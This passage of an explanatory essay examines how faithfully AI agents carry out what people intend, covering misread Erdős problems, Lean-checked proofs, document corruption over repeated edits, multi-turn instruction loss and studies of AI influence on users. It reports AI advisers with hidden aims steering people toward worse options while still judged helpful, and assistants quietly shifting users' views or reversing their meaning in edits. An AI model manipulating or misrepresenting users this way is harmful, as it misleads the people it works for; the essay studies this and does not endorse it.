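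The economist's instruction has a requirement gap for the reasons above, and it can also have a model gap. Suppose she tells the agent that the panel will read every word, but the panel has forty applications and reads only first paragraphs. A review that builds slowly to its conclusion would be what she meant, but it would fail in its purpose because she was wrong about the panel. If she had not mentioned how the panel reads and the agent had assumed the panel would read every word, the mistake would have been the agent's.

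Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed. For the requirement gap, someone would need the principal's verdict on everything the software might do, which is too much to record. A program could predict her verdicts instead, but it can match every verdict she has given and still get the next one wrong.

Intellectual tasks can be easier to specify when both the intent and the environment have strict bounds. One example is an 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds two whole numbers between 0 and 255. For inputs x and y, it should output (x + y) mod 256, meaning that the total starts again from 0 when it reaches 256. This formula gives the right answer for all 65,536 pairs of inputs, but it covers only the arithmetic. Anyone who also cares about the circuit's speed or power use has to write more requirements, which may have gaps of their own.

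### Correct answers to questions Erdős didn't mean

Mathematics should be one of the easiest subjects to specify, because its terms have exact definitions. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In December 2025, as Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report, a team led from Google DeepMind ran a research agent called Aletheia on the 700 that the site then listed as open. Aletheia's own checking left 212 answers that might be correct. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them:

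| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not for the intended problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 63 mathematically correct answers, only 13 addressed the question that Erdős seems to have meant. For nine of those 13, the literature already contained a solution.

Aletheia probably misread fewer than four in five of all the problems. A misreading often made a problem trivial, and an agent solves trivial problems more often, so misreadings were probably over-represented among the correct answers. For example, if Aletheia had misread 100 problems and solved half of them, and read the other 600 properly and solved 13, the results would look the same, although it would have understood six problems out of seven.

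The most common cause was missing context. Some technical terms have several accepted definitions, and Bloom's site explains which ones it uses, but nobody had given Aletheia that explanation. In other cases the written problem was wrong because of an error on the website or in Erdős's own papers. For example, the site accurately copied problem 75 from a 1995 paper in which Erdős had misstated it, though he had stated it correctly elsewhere. An agent that followed the 1995 wording exactly would have solved the wrong problem.

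Erdős died in 1996, so the mathematicians couldn't ask him what he meant. They had to infer it from his other papers and from what he would have found worth asking. Feng and colleagues say that the longest and hardest part of the project was finding out whether the correct answers were already in the literature and whether they addressed the intended problems. Aletheia could have used one of the same clues. If an agent finds a one-line answer to a problem that has been listed as open for years, it may have misread the question. The clue isn't conclusive, because some of these problems were easy. On Lean Zulip (2025), a forum for users of the proof language Lean, Bloom accepted a proof of problem 124 as correct for the question Erdős had asked in at least one source. He added that the problem was very easy and that he doubted anyone had thought seriously about it before.

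These results are long out of date as a measure of mathematical ability. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI released more than 700 proofs in October 2026, which solved many of the Erdős problems in its benchmark. But an agent that solves more problems also produces more answers that someone has to check against the intended question.

### What people had to check in the Riemann proof

Lean can take over much of the other checking. A computer checks each step of a proof written in Lean and rejects the proof if any step fails. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis states that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from the negative even numbers, have a real part of one half. These points are closely connected to how the prime numbers are spread out.

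The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Programs compiled the code and checked the proof, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was identical to the statement in Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics. According to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), all 175,187 modules of the code passed. But experts in Lean and number theory had to vet the statement, because no program could check whether it expressed what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.

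Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows how easy it is to misstate a theorem in Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The post's two-line Lean version looks right at first glance, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

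Lean would accept that statement as well formed, but nobody could prove it, so people would notice the mistake. A mistake that weakens the statement is more dangerous. If the statement covered only n = 3, which mathematicians proved in the eighteenth century, a proof would pass every check but establish much less than its readers believed. In most of Aletheia's unintended answers, the misreading likewise made the problem easier.

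The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its formal statement in Mathlib is short and rests on definitions that experts have examined. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had also described the statement before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. The economist gets similar protection if she writes down what she wants before she sees the draft.

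Other statements are much harder to check. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Xena's writer had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones carefully. Xena also reports that OpenAI supplied Lean code with about 290 of its October papers, and that in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily assume so.

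The formal and written versions of a proof can also differ in less obvious ways. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) describes a comparison of an OpenAI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern fluid flow, with its Lean version. The Lean version needed a stronger assumption in one place, so it proved a weaker result.

Lean would have helped Feng and colleagues with the 137 flawed answers. It would have been less useful for deciding whether what the other 63 proved was interesting, as Joseph Myers pointed out in a Lean Zulip discussion of their study (2026), and someone would still have had to know what Erdős was asking.

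### Turning intent into checks

For software, some researchers want AI to help specify what a program should do as well as write it. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the title phrase to mean automatically translating what a user informally wants into specifications that a program can check. Suppose someone asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. She may want to keep one 2, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop both, which gives 1, 3, 4. A specification can be as simple as one example with the right answer, or it can be a general rule. The rule "every number in the result appears exactly once in the original list" would show that she wants both 2s removed.

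Such a specification can itself be wrong, and only the user knows what she meant. Lahiri proposes testing whether it is sound, meaning it accepts correct results, and complete, meaning it rejects incorrect ones. A tester can take examples with known answers and estimate soundness by checking whether the specification accepts those answers, and completeness by altering the answers and counting how many of the altered ones it rejects.

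In one case, GPT-4 had written a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required that every element of the result appear in both lists and that none appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". Suppose the lists are 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4. The specification accepts the right answer, 2, 3, so it is sound on this example. It does less well on some wrong answers:

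| Wrong answer | Does the specification reject it? |
|---|---|
| 2, 5 | Yes, because 5 isn't in both lists |
| 2, 2, 3 | Yes, because 2 appears twice |
| 2 | No |
| An empty list | No |

The specification rejects two of the four wrong answers, so its completeness here is 50%. A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. Requiring that an element appear in the result if and only if it appears in both lists raises the score to 100%. The percentage depends on which wrong answers the tester tries, and Lahiri notes that these should resemble mistakes that people and AI actually make.

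A system called TiCoder generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which their results differ and asks the user which result is right. If she wants a program that finds the elements shared by two lists, it might ask whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If she says no, it discards the programs that keep repeats. Lahiri reports a study in which 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it. The study was small and used benchmark problems, which have definite right answers.

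People can judge a particular case more easily than they can state a rule, and TiCoder makes good use of this. The economist's agent could do the same by showing her two possible endings. But this method finds only the points on which the candidates differ. If every draft uses the faulty data set, the agent won't ask about it. Similarly, if every candidate program for the key-value store had kept the data, nobody would have had a reason to ask whether to keep it.

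She could also try writing a program to check that the review fits on two pages, that every study it cites exists and that each side of the debate gets at least 40% of the space. She would test these checks, as Lahiri suggests, on reviews she has been happy with and drafts she would reject. The checks aren't sound, because they might fail a good review when nearly all the evidence supports one side. They are also incomplete on the point she cares about, because they might pass the pitch to the panel, which can give both sides equal space before claiming that neither has studied what matters.

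*Agents as Software* (2026) proposes specifications for agents themselves, which could include conditions in ordinary language, such as "The review must be even-handed." That condition would be closer to what she means than a rule about space, but a person or a model would have to judge whether a draft meets it, and she would need to test those judgments too.

### When more detail makes things worse

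Adding a detail to the economist's instructions helps only if it rules out a larger share of the drafts she doesn't want than of those she does. Every detail rules out some drafts, but writing down as much as she can won't necessarily leave drafts that are closer to what she wants.

Suppose ten possible drafts fit her instruction and she would be happy with four of them. An agent that picked one at random would please her 40% of the time. If she adds "no invented studies", she might eliminate five bad drafts and no good ones, which raises the figure to 80%. If she instead adds "only studies since 2015", she might eliminate two bad drafts and three good ones, because those three begin with the early-1990s research that started the current debate. The figure then drops to 20%.

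Software tests that are too specific reject good work in the same way. Krentsel and colleagues report that an audit of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix bugs in real programs, removed some tasks because their tests rejected valid fixes.

Detailed instructions can also preserve the principal's own mistakes. If the economist asks only for the evidence on jobs, a good agent may come across the sociologists' interviews with employers and tell her about them. If she lists six economics journals and tells it to search nowhere else, it is unlikely to find them. Half the participants in Petridis and colleagues' study dictated sources in this way, often to stop the AI from making things up. This may well work, but it also confines the agent to what they already know. Similarly, the misstated version of problem 75 was exact enough to solve, so nothing in it prompted Aletheia to check whether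 Erdős had meant something else.

The economist can't choose to include only correct details, even if correct details always help, because she would already have left out any she knew to be wrong. Some details are also right only in the circumstances she has in mind. For example, equal space for both sides is a good rule if the evidence divides evenly, but she may be asking for the review partly because she doesn't know whether it does.

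She can reduce the risk by giving her reasons. If she writes "search economics journals, because the panel will be economists", an agent that finds a sociologist on the panel can see that the reason no longer holds and ask her about it. Strict wording is best for limits she would keep whatever the agent found, such as the page limit and the ban on invented studies.

An experiment could help show how much detail works best. Each participant in Petridis and colleagues' study wrote two specifications. Researchers could give both to the same agent, then ask the participant which result was closer to what they meant, without telling them which specification had produced it. The longer specifications might produce closer results, particularly with weaker agents. But they take time to write, and specifying every sentence of the economist's review would mean writing the review.

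## What happens to intent during long tasks

Even when the economist has written a good instruction and the agent has understood it, the review can move away from what she meant over a long task. The agent may lose parts of her request or her material as it edits and summarises. She may also change what she wants, sometimes because of what the agent has shown her. Such a change makes fidelity harder to measure, though it isn't necessarily anyone's failure.

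### Twenty edits to the same document

Most requests to edit a document imply that everything else in it should stay the same. If the economist asks the agent to group her notes on forty studies by method, she expects the estimates to keep their minus signs, even though she doesn't say so.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested whether models meet this condition. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, comes from Microsoft Research and contains 310 sets of real documents and editing tasks from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each task is paired with another that reverses it. For example, a model splits a charity's accounts into a file for each type of expense, and then a fresh session of the model merges the files back in date order. If both edits are right, the result matches the original, so the researchers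 can measure the damage without writing a correct answer for every task. They compare only content, so changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg in a recipe doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g does.

The researchers put 19 models through ten of these round trips, or 20 edits. These are some of the results:

| Model | Match with original after 2 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a large failure by then |
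|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 71.5% |

A large failure is a round trip that lowers the score by at least ten points. The top three models lost an average of 25%, and all 19 lost an average of 50%. Python code was the only field in which most models finished with at least 98%. Scores were lower on longer documents. GPT 5.4 ended at 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 59.9% on documents of 10,000.

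The four models that Laban and colleagues tested with basic tools for handling files and running code lost 6 more points on average than they did without them. But in Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the researchers caution that these tools were much simpler than those in commercial products, which can reduce the losses by checking each step and using software made for the type of document. They call the benchmark a stress test that doesn't measure whether a model completed the task or satisfied its user.

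The models are also several generations old, and such results can quickly become outdated. In *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.7% on extracting schedules from clinical trial protocols, while Opus 5, released five months later, scored 86.0%.

A wrong figure is a lapse of skill, but enough wrong figures can also make a review unfaithful to what a person intended. Suppose a researcher wants an even-handed survey of 40 studies, but most of the errors fall on the studies that found job losses. The survey is then no longer even-handed. She may not notice, because the best models mostly altered content, while weaker ones mostly deleted it. She can detect a missing study by counting 39 in her notes instead of 40, but a changed estimate doesn't affect the count.

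### Why small losses add up, and why they may not add up evenly

If an agent keeps 99% of the content at each step, it keeps about 82% after 20 steps (0.99²⁰). If it keeps 98% at each step, it ends with about 67%. The best models' results fall in this range. Gemini 3.1 Pro's final score matches a steady loss of about 1% per edit, and GPT 5.4's matches a loss of about 1.7%.

This arithmetic assumes that each step removes the same share of what is left, regardless of earlier losses. The actual losses slowed. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7% in its first two edits, and if every later pair had removed the same share, it would have ended at about 56% instead of 71.5%. One likely reason is that once a document's fragile parts are gone, it has less left to lose. Another is that most document sets had fewer than ten tasks, so the tasks repeated. Even so, when the researchers extended the test to 100 edits, GPT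 5.4 kept losing content and fell below 60%.

One loss can also cause others. If the agent files a study under the wrong method at the third step, every later summary of that group will be wrong too. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models as users added requirements to a program over eight turns. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the programs lost some previously correct behaviour, and later turns rarely restored it.

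An average of 82% could come from losing about a fifth of every review, or from ruining 18 reviews in 100 and leaving the rest perfect. DELEGATE-52's results are closer to the second pattern. Models completed some round trips almost perfectly, then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. These large failures account for about 80% of the total damage. Only 14% of GPT 5.4's runs had one by the second edit, so an economist who found her agent's first few edits flawless would still know little about how the twentieth would turn out.

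### When the request arrives in pieces

An agent can also lose the instruction itself. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so software that runs agents for hours periodically condenses the record of their work. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey of such software, lists dropping the user's constraints during this step as a recurring failure. The economist's agent might keep "two pages on the minimum wage" in its notes but not her warning about the faulty data set.

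Models can go wrong even when the whole conversation is still in their context. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took complete instructions and had a simulated user reveal them a piece at a time. In one example, the user asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Over the next few turns, the user adds that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. The right answer is five hours, but a model that replies before the user mentions the melting might say three.

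Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance averaged 90% when models got the whole instruction at once and 65% when they got it in pieces. Given pieces, the models tended to guess at missing details, offer a full solution too early, and keep relying on it after new information had made it wrong. Their best conversations were only slightly worse than with the whole instruction, but the gap between their best and worst grew much more, so the same request could get a good answer in one conversation and a bad one in another.

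Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame the losses on a mismatch between how people express themselves and how models read them. If a user ignores a wrong answer and adds another detail, the model may take this as approval. Liu and colleagues reduced the losses by having a second model, with notes on the user's habits, rewrite the conversation as one explicit instruction. They also argue that bigger models and better training can't close the gap alone, because the user's words leave out information that no model can recover. This argument applies well to the economist, who forgets to mention things, but less well to this test, because the simulated user has supplied every detail by the end.

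Later results support this distinction. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to answer a request given in pieces as they would answer it whole, and recovered 92% to 100% of the original performance. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026) still found losses in all five models it tested, though their size varied widely between models and tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (September 2026) studied models that look things up before they answer. Most did worse over several turns, but at least one kept nearly all of its single-turn performance. With some lookup methods, combining the conversation into one request closed the gap completely. The economist can do this herself by restating the whole request in a new message after she changes her mind about several details.

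### What commanders meant

People also lose intent when they pass it along. Armies have long planned for this by having commanders state the purpose of an order along with the order, so that subordinates can act sensibly when the plan fails. Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer, tested how well this works in a study of four battalions, which he describes in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*.

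Each battalion commander wrote orders for a defensive operation and included a statement of intent. The four company commanders in each battalion had a week to write their own orders based on these, which they then presented to the battalion commander. The company commanders then faced two unexpected situations. In one, the company could no longer carry out its mission but could still serve the battalion's larger aim. In the other, the company had completed its mission easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders said what they expected each company to do, and later judged whether the company commanders' decisions matched.

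Company commanders' decisions matched their battalion commanders' intent in 17 of 32 cases, or 53%. Shattuck also gives a stricter count of 11 of 32, or 34%, which excludes six of those matches. In three of the six, the company commander had misread the situation and reached the right decision by coincidence. In the other three, the decision was substantially different, but the battalion commander accepted it because the company commander was thinking along the right lines.

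Company commanders who failed generally hadn't referred to the statement of intent. Some kept to their assigned mission after events had made it pointless. Sometimes a company commander and their superior understood a word such as "delay" differently, much as the economist and her agent might understand "review" differently. Company commanders had served under their superiors for anywhere from a week to 21 months, and the length of time made no clear difference. That is a little discouraging for anyone who hopes an agent will come to understand them over time, although 16 people are too few to settle the point.

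The study is useful for judging AI mainly because it shows that perfect agreement is an unreasonable standard. Trained officers who shared a doctrine and had a week to study a written statement of purpose still often made different choices from the ones their commanders wanted.

But 53% shouldn't be treated as a pass mark for agents. The 32 cases weren't independent, and even if they had been, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 69%. Shattuck's surprises were also meant to strain the orders, so subordinates presumably match their commanders more often in ordinary conditions. Nobody knows how often a sensible officer who had never read the orders would have matched the commander by chance. The figure also can't be compared with DELEGATE-52's, because it counts matching decisions, while DELEGATE-52 measures how much of a document survives.

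For a fairer baseline, a tester would give the economist's agent and a human research assistant the same instruction and the same surprise, such as news halfway through the review that a central study has been withdrawn. The economist would say beforehand what she would want them to do, as the battalion commanders did, and the tester would count how often each did it.

Agents now delegate work to other agents. A senior agent might divide the economist's forty studies among four others and write the review from their reports. Su (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, tested eight models in senior roles modelled on peer review, appeal courts and parliamentary inquiries. When Su planted an error in a lower court's procedure, the senior agents adopted it in only 2.9% of rulings. They did much worse at passing on caveats. In up to 65% of the claims they cited, they dropped limitations that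 the witness had stated. If a junior agent reports that a study found job losses "in fast-food restaurants only", the panel may read that it found job losses. Reminding the senior agents of their duties reduced such failures but didn't eliminate them, and it also changed their behaviour when there was nothing to correct.

### Finding out what one wants

The economist's intent usually changes while the agent works, because she starts with what Bratman would call a partial plan and fills it in as she goes. The discussion so far has assumed that her intent stays the same.

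A draft helps because it gives her something definite to react to. Suppose the first draft opens with teenagers' jobs, and she skips ahead to the part about hours and asks the agent to put hours first. She may have recognised a preference she already had, or she may have had none and decided only then. Or the section on hours may have been so well written that it persuaded her hours mattered more than she had thought. The record of the conversation looks the same in all three cases.

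These cases differ in how she would have responded to a different draft. If she would have asked for hours first after reading any competent draft, the agent helped her find out what she wanted. If she would have asked for whatever the first draft did best, the agent supplied the preference. Experimenters can test this by showing different first drafts to two groups, since one person can't see two different drafts first.

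### Experiments on changing people's minds

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment of this kind, which used models that preceded ChatGPT. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected the opinions people expressed both in their posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and in a survey afterwards, so the writers hadn't merely accepted convenient sentences they disagreed with.

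Expertise doesn't seem to give much protection. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reported a trial in which 50 specialists in causal inference analysed data and recommended a policy. They worked with Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). Their task was to advise an imaginary farming cooperative on whether to extend an advisory service to all its farms or end it, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site.

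The analysis involved four decisions with two defensible options each, such as how to measure productivity. A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

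The agent also leaned one way or the other on the final recommendation, but the direct effect was small enough to be chance. Its influence came earlier, in the four technical decisions. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips on those decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. For the economist, this suggests the agent's choice of which studies count as comparable could decide what her review concludes, even if she writes the conclusion herself.

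More than half of the specialists rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated points the agent had made, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

The specialists may have been right to listen, since both options were reasonable and a specialist should be open to a good argument. IT之家 also reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The agent seems to have improved the work considerably while making it less the specialists' own.

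Writing assistants can change a person's meaning without favoring either side of a question. In a study reported in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White et al., 2026), 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Of the 55 who could use a model, about half relied on it heavily. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people with no model. Heavy users also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them.

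The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but people chose how much to use it. Those with no strong opinion about money may have been the most willing to let the model write, which would explain some of the neutral essays. People who used it only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of people without access.

A second part of the study avoids this problem by starting from existing essays. In 2021, 86 students had written about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to three models. The students' revisions were small and went in different directions, while the models' were larger and made the essays more alike. This happened to some extent even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars "do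 not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed this to say that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits.

The expert's comments may have encouraged some rewriting that the instruction ruled out, and all three models were small and inexpensive. But an edit that reverses a comparison is unfaithful whatever prompted it. The student may not notice the reversal, because the new sentence is grammatical and still ends by saying that America isn't ready.

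### Measuring fidelity when intent has moved

If an agent has changed what the economist wants, her approval partly reflects the agent's influence and can be weak evidence that it did what she intended. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about purchases or personal problems. Some advisers secretly aimed to promote a worse option, and they made the odds that people preferred such an option roughly five to eight times as high.

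In the financial scenarios, 97.5% of people called the neutral adviser helpful, and 86.8% said the same of the adviser with a hidden aim. If an adviser is equally likely to be either kind, learning that its user found it helpful raises the probability that it is neutral from 50% to about 53% (97.5 ÷ (97.5 + 86.8)). An ordinary agent has no hidden aim, but its user's approval could be equally weak evidence that she would have wanted the same thing without the agent.

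The economist could record her intent before the agent starts. The note would show her if she later changed her mind, though it might not stop the agent from influencing her. Many of the specialists in the Anthropic trial took a side and then switched. The note would also cover only what she had decided by then. If she wrote "even-handed" and later learned that nearly all the good evidence supports one side, a tester who held her to the note would mark down an agent for helping her learn something. Nor would the note settle whether hours should come first if she hadn't thought about it.

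A tester can pick up decisions a person makes during a long task by asking her again at intervals what she wants. If an agent is drafting a review for her, the tester might ask every week, before she sees the new draft, how pointed she wants the review to be, from 1 to 10. If her answer jumps from 3 to 7 after a particular draft, the tester knows where to look for the cause. Slow changes are harder to catch. If she says 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 over five weeks, and each draft matches her latest answer, the agent looks faithful every time, so the tester also has to compare the last answer with the first. Even then, the tester can't tell whether the agent changed her mind or she would have got to 7 by herself. The questions also take up her time, and being asked every week about pointedness may make her think people expect a pointed review.

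Researchers can separate an agent's influence on intent from changes that would have happened anyway only by comparing its users with people who worked without it. Suppose they randomly assign a hundred economists to plan a review with an agent and a hundred to plan one without. Any large difference in what the two groups end up wanting is probably due to the agent. Researchers can learn little about a particular economist this way, because nobody knows what she would have wanted in the other group. They also can't treat the unaided group's work as a standard of fidelity, because people working alone fail to write what they mean too.

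Comparing people who used an agent with people who worked alone can miss a large influence if the agent pushes different people in different directions. In the Anthropic trial, specialists chose option A about 86% of the time when the agent favoured A and about 14% of the time when it favoured B. Across both groups, they chose A about half the time. If people working alone also chose A half the time, the comparison would show no effect. Herdagdelen and colleagues found the effect because they compared agents that favoured opposite options.

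People whom AI has never influenced are also getting harder to find. Abdulhai and colleagues used essays from 2021 partly because the students wrote them before ChatGPT existed. A control group recruited today can work without an agent during the study, but many of its members will have spent years reading and writing with one.
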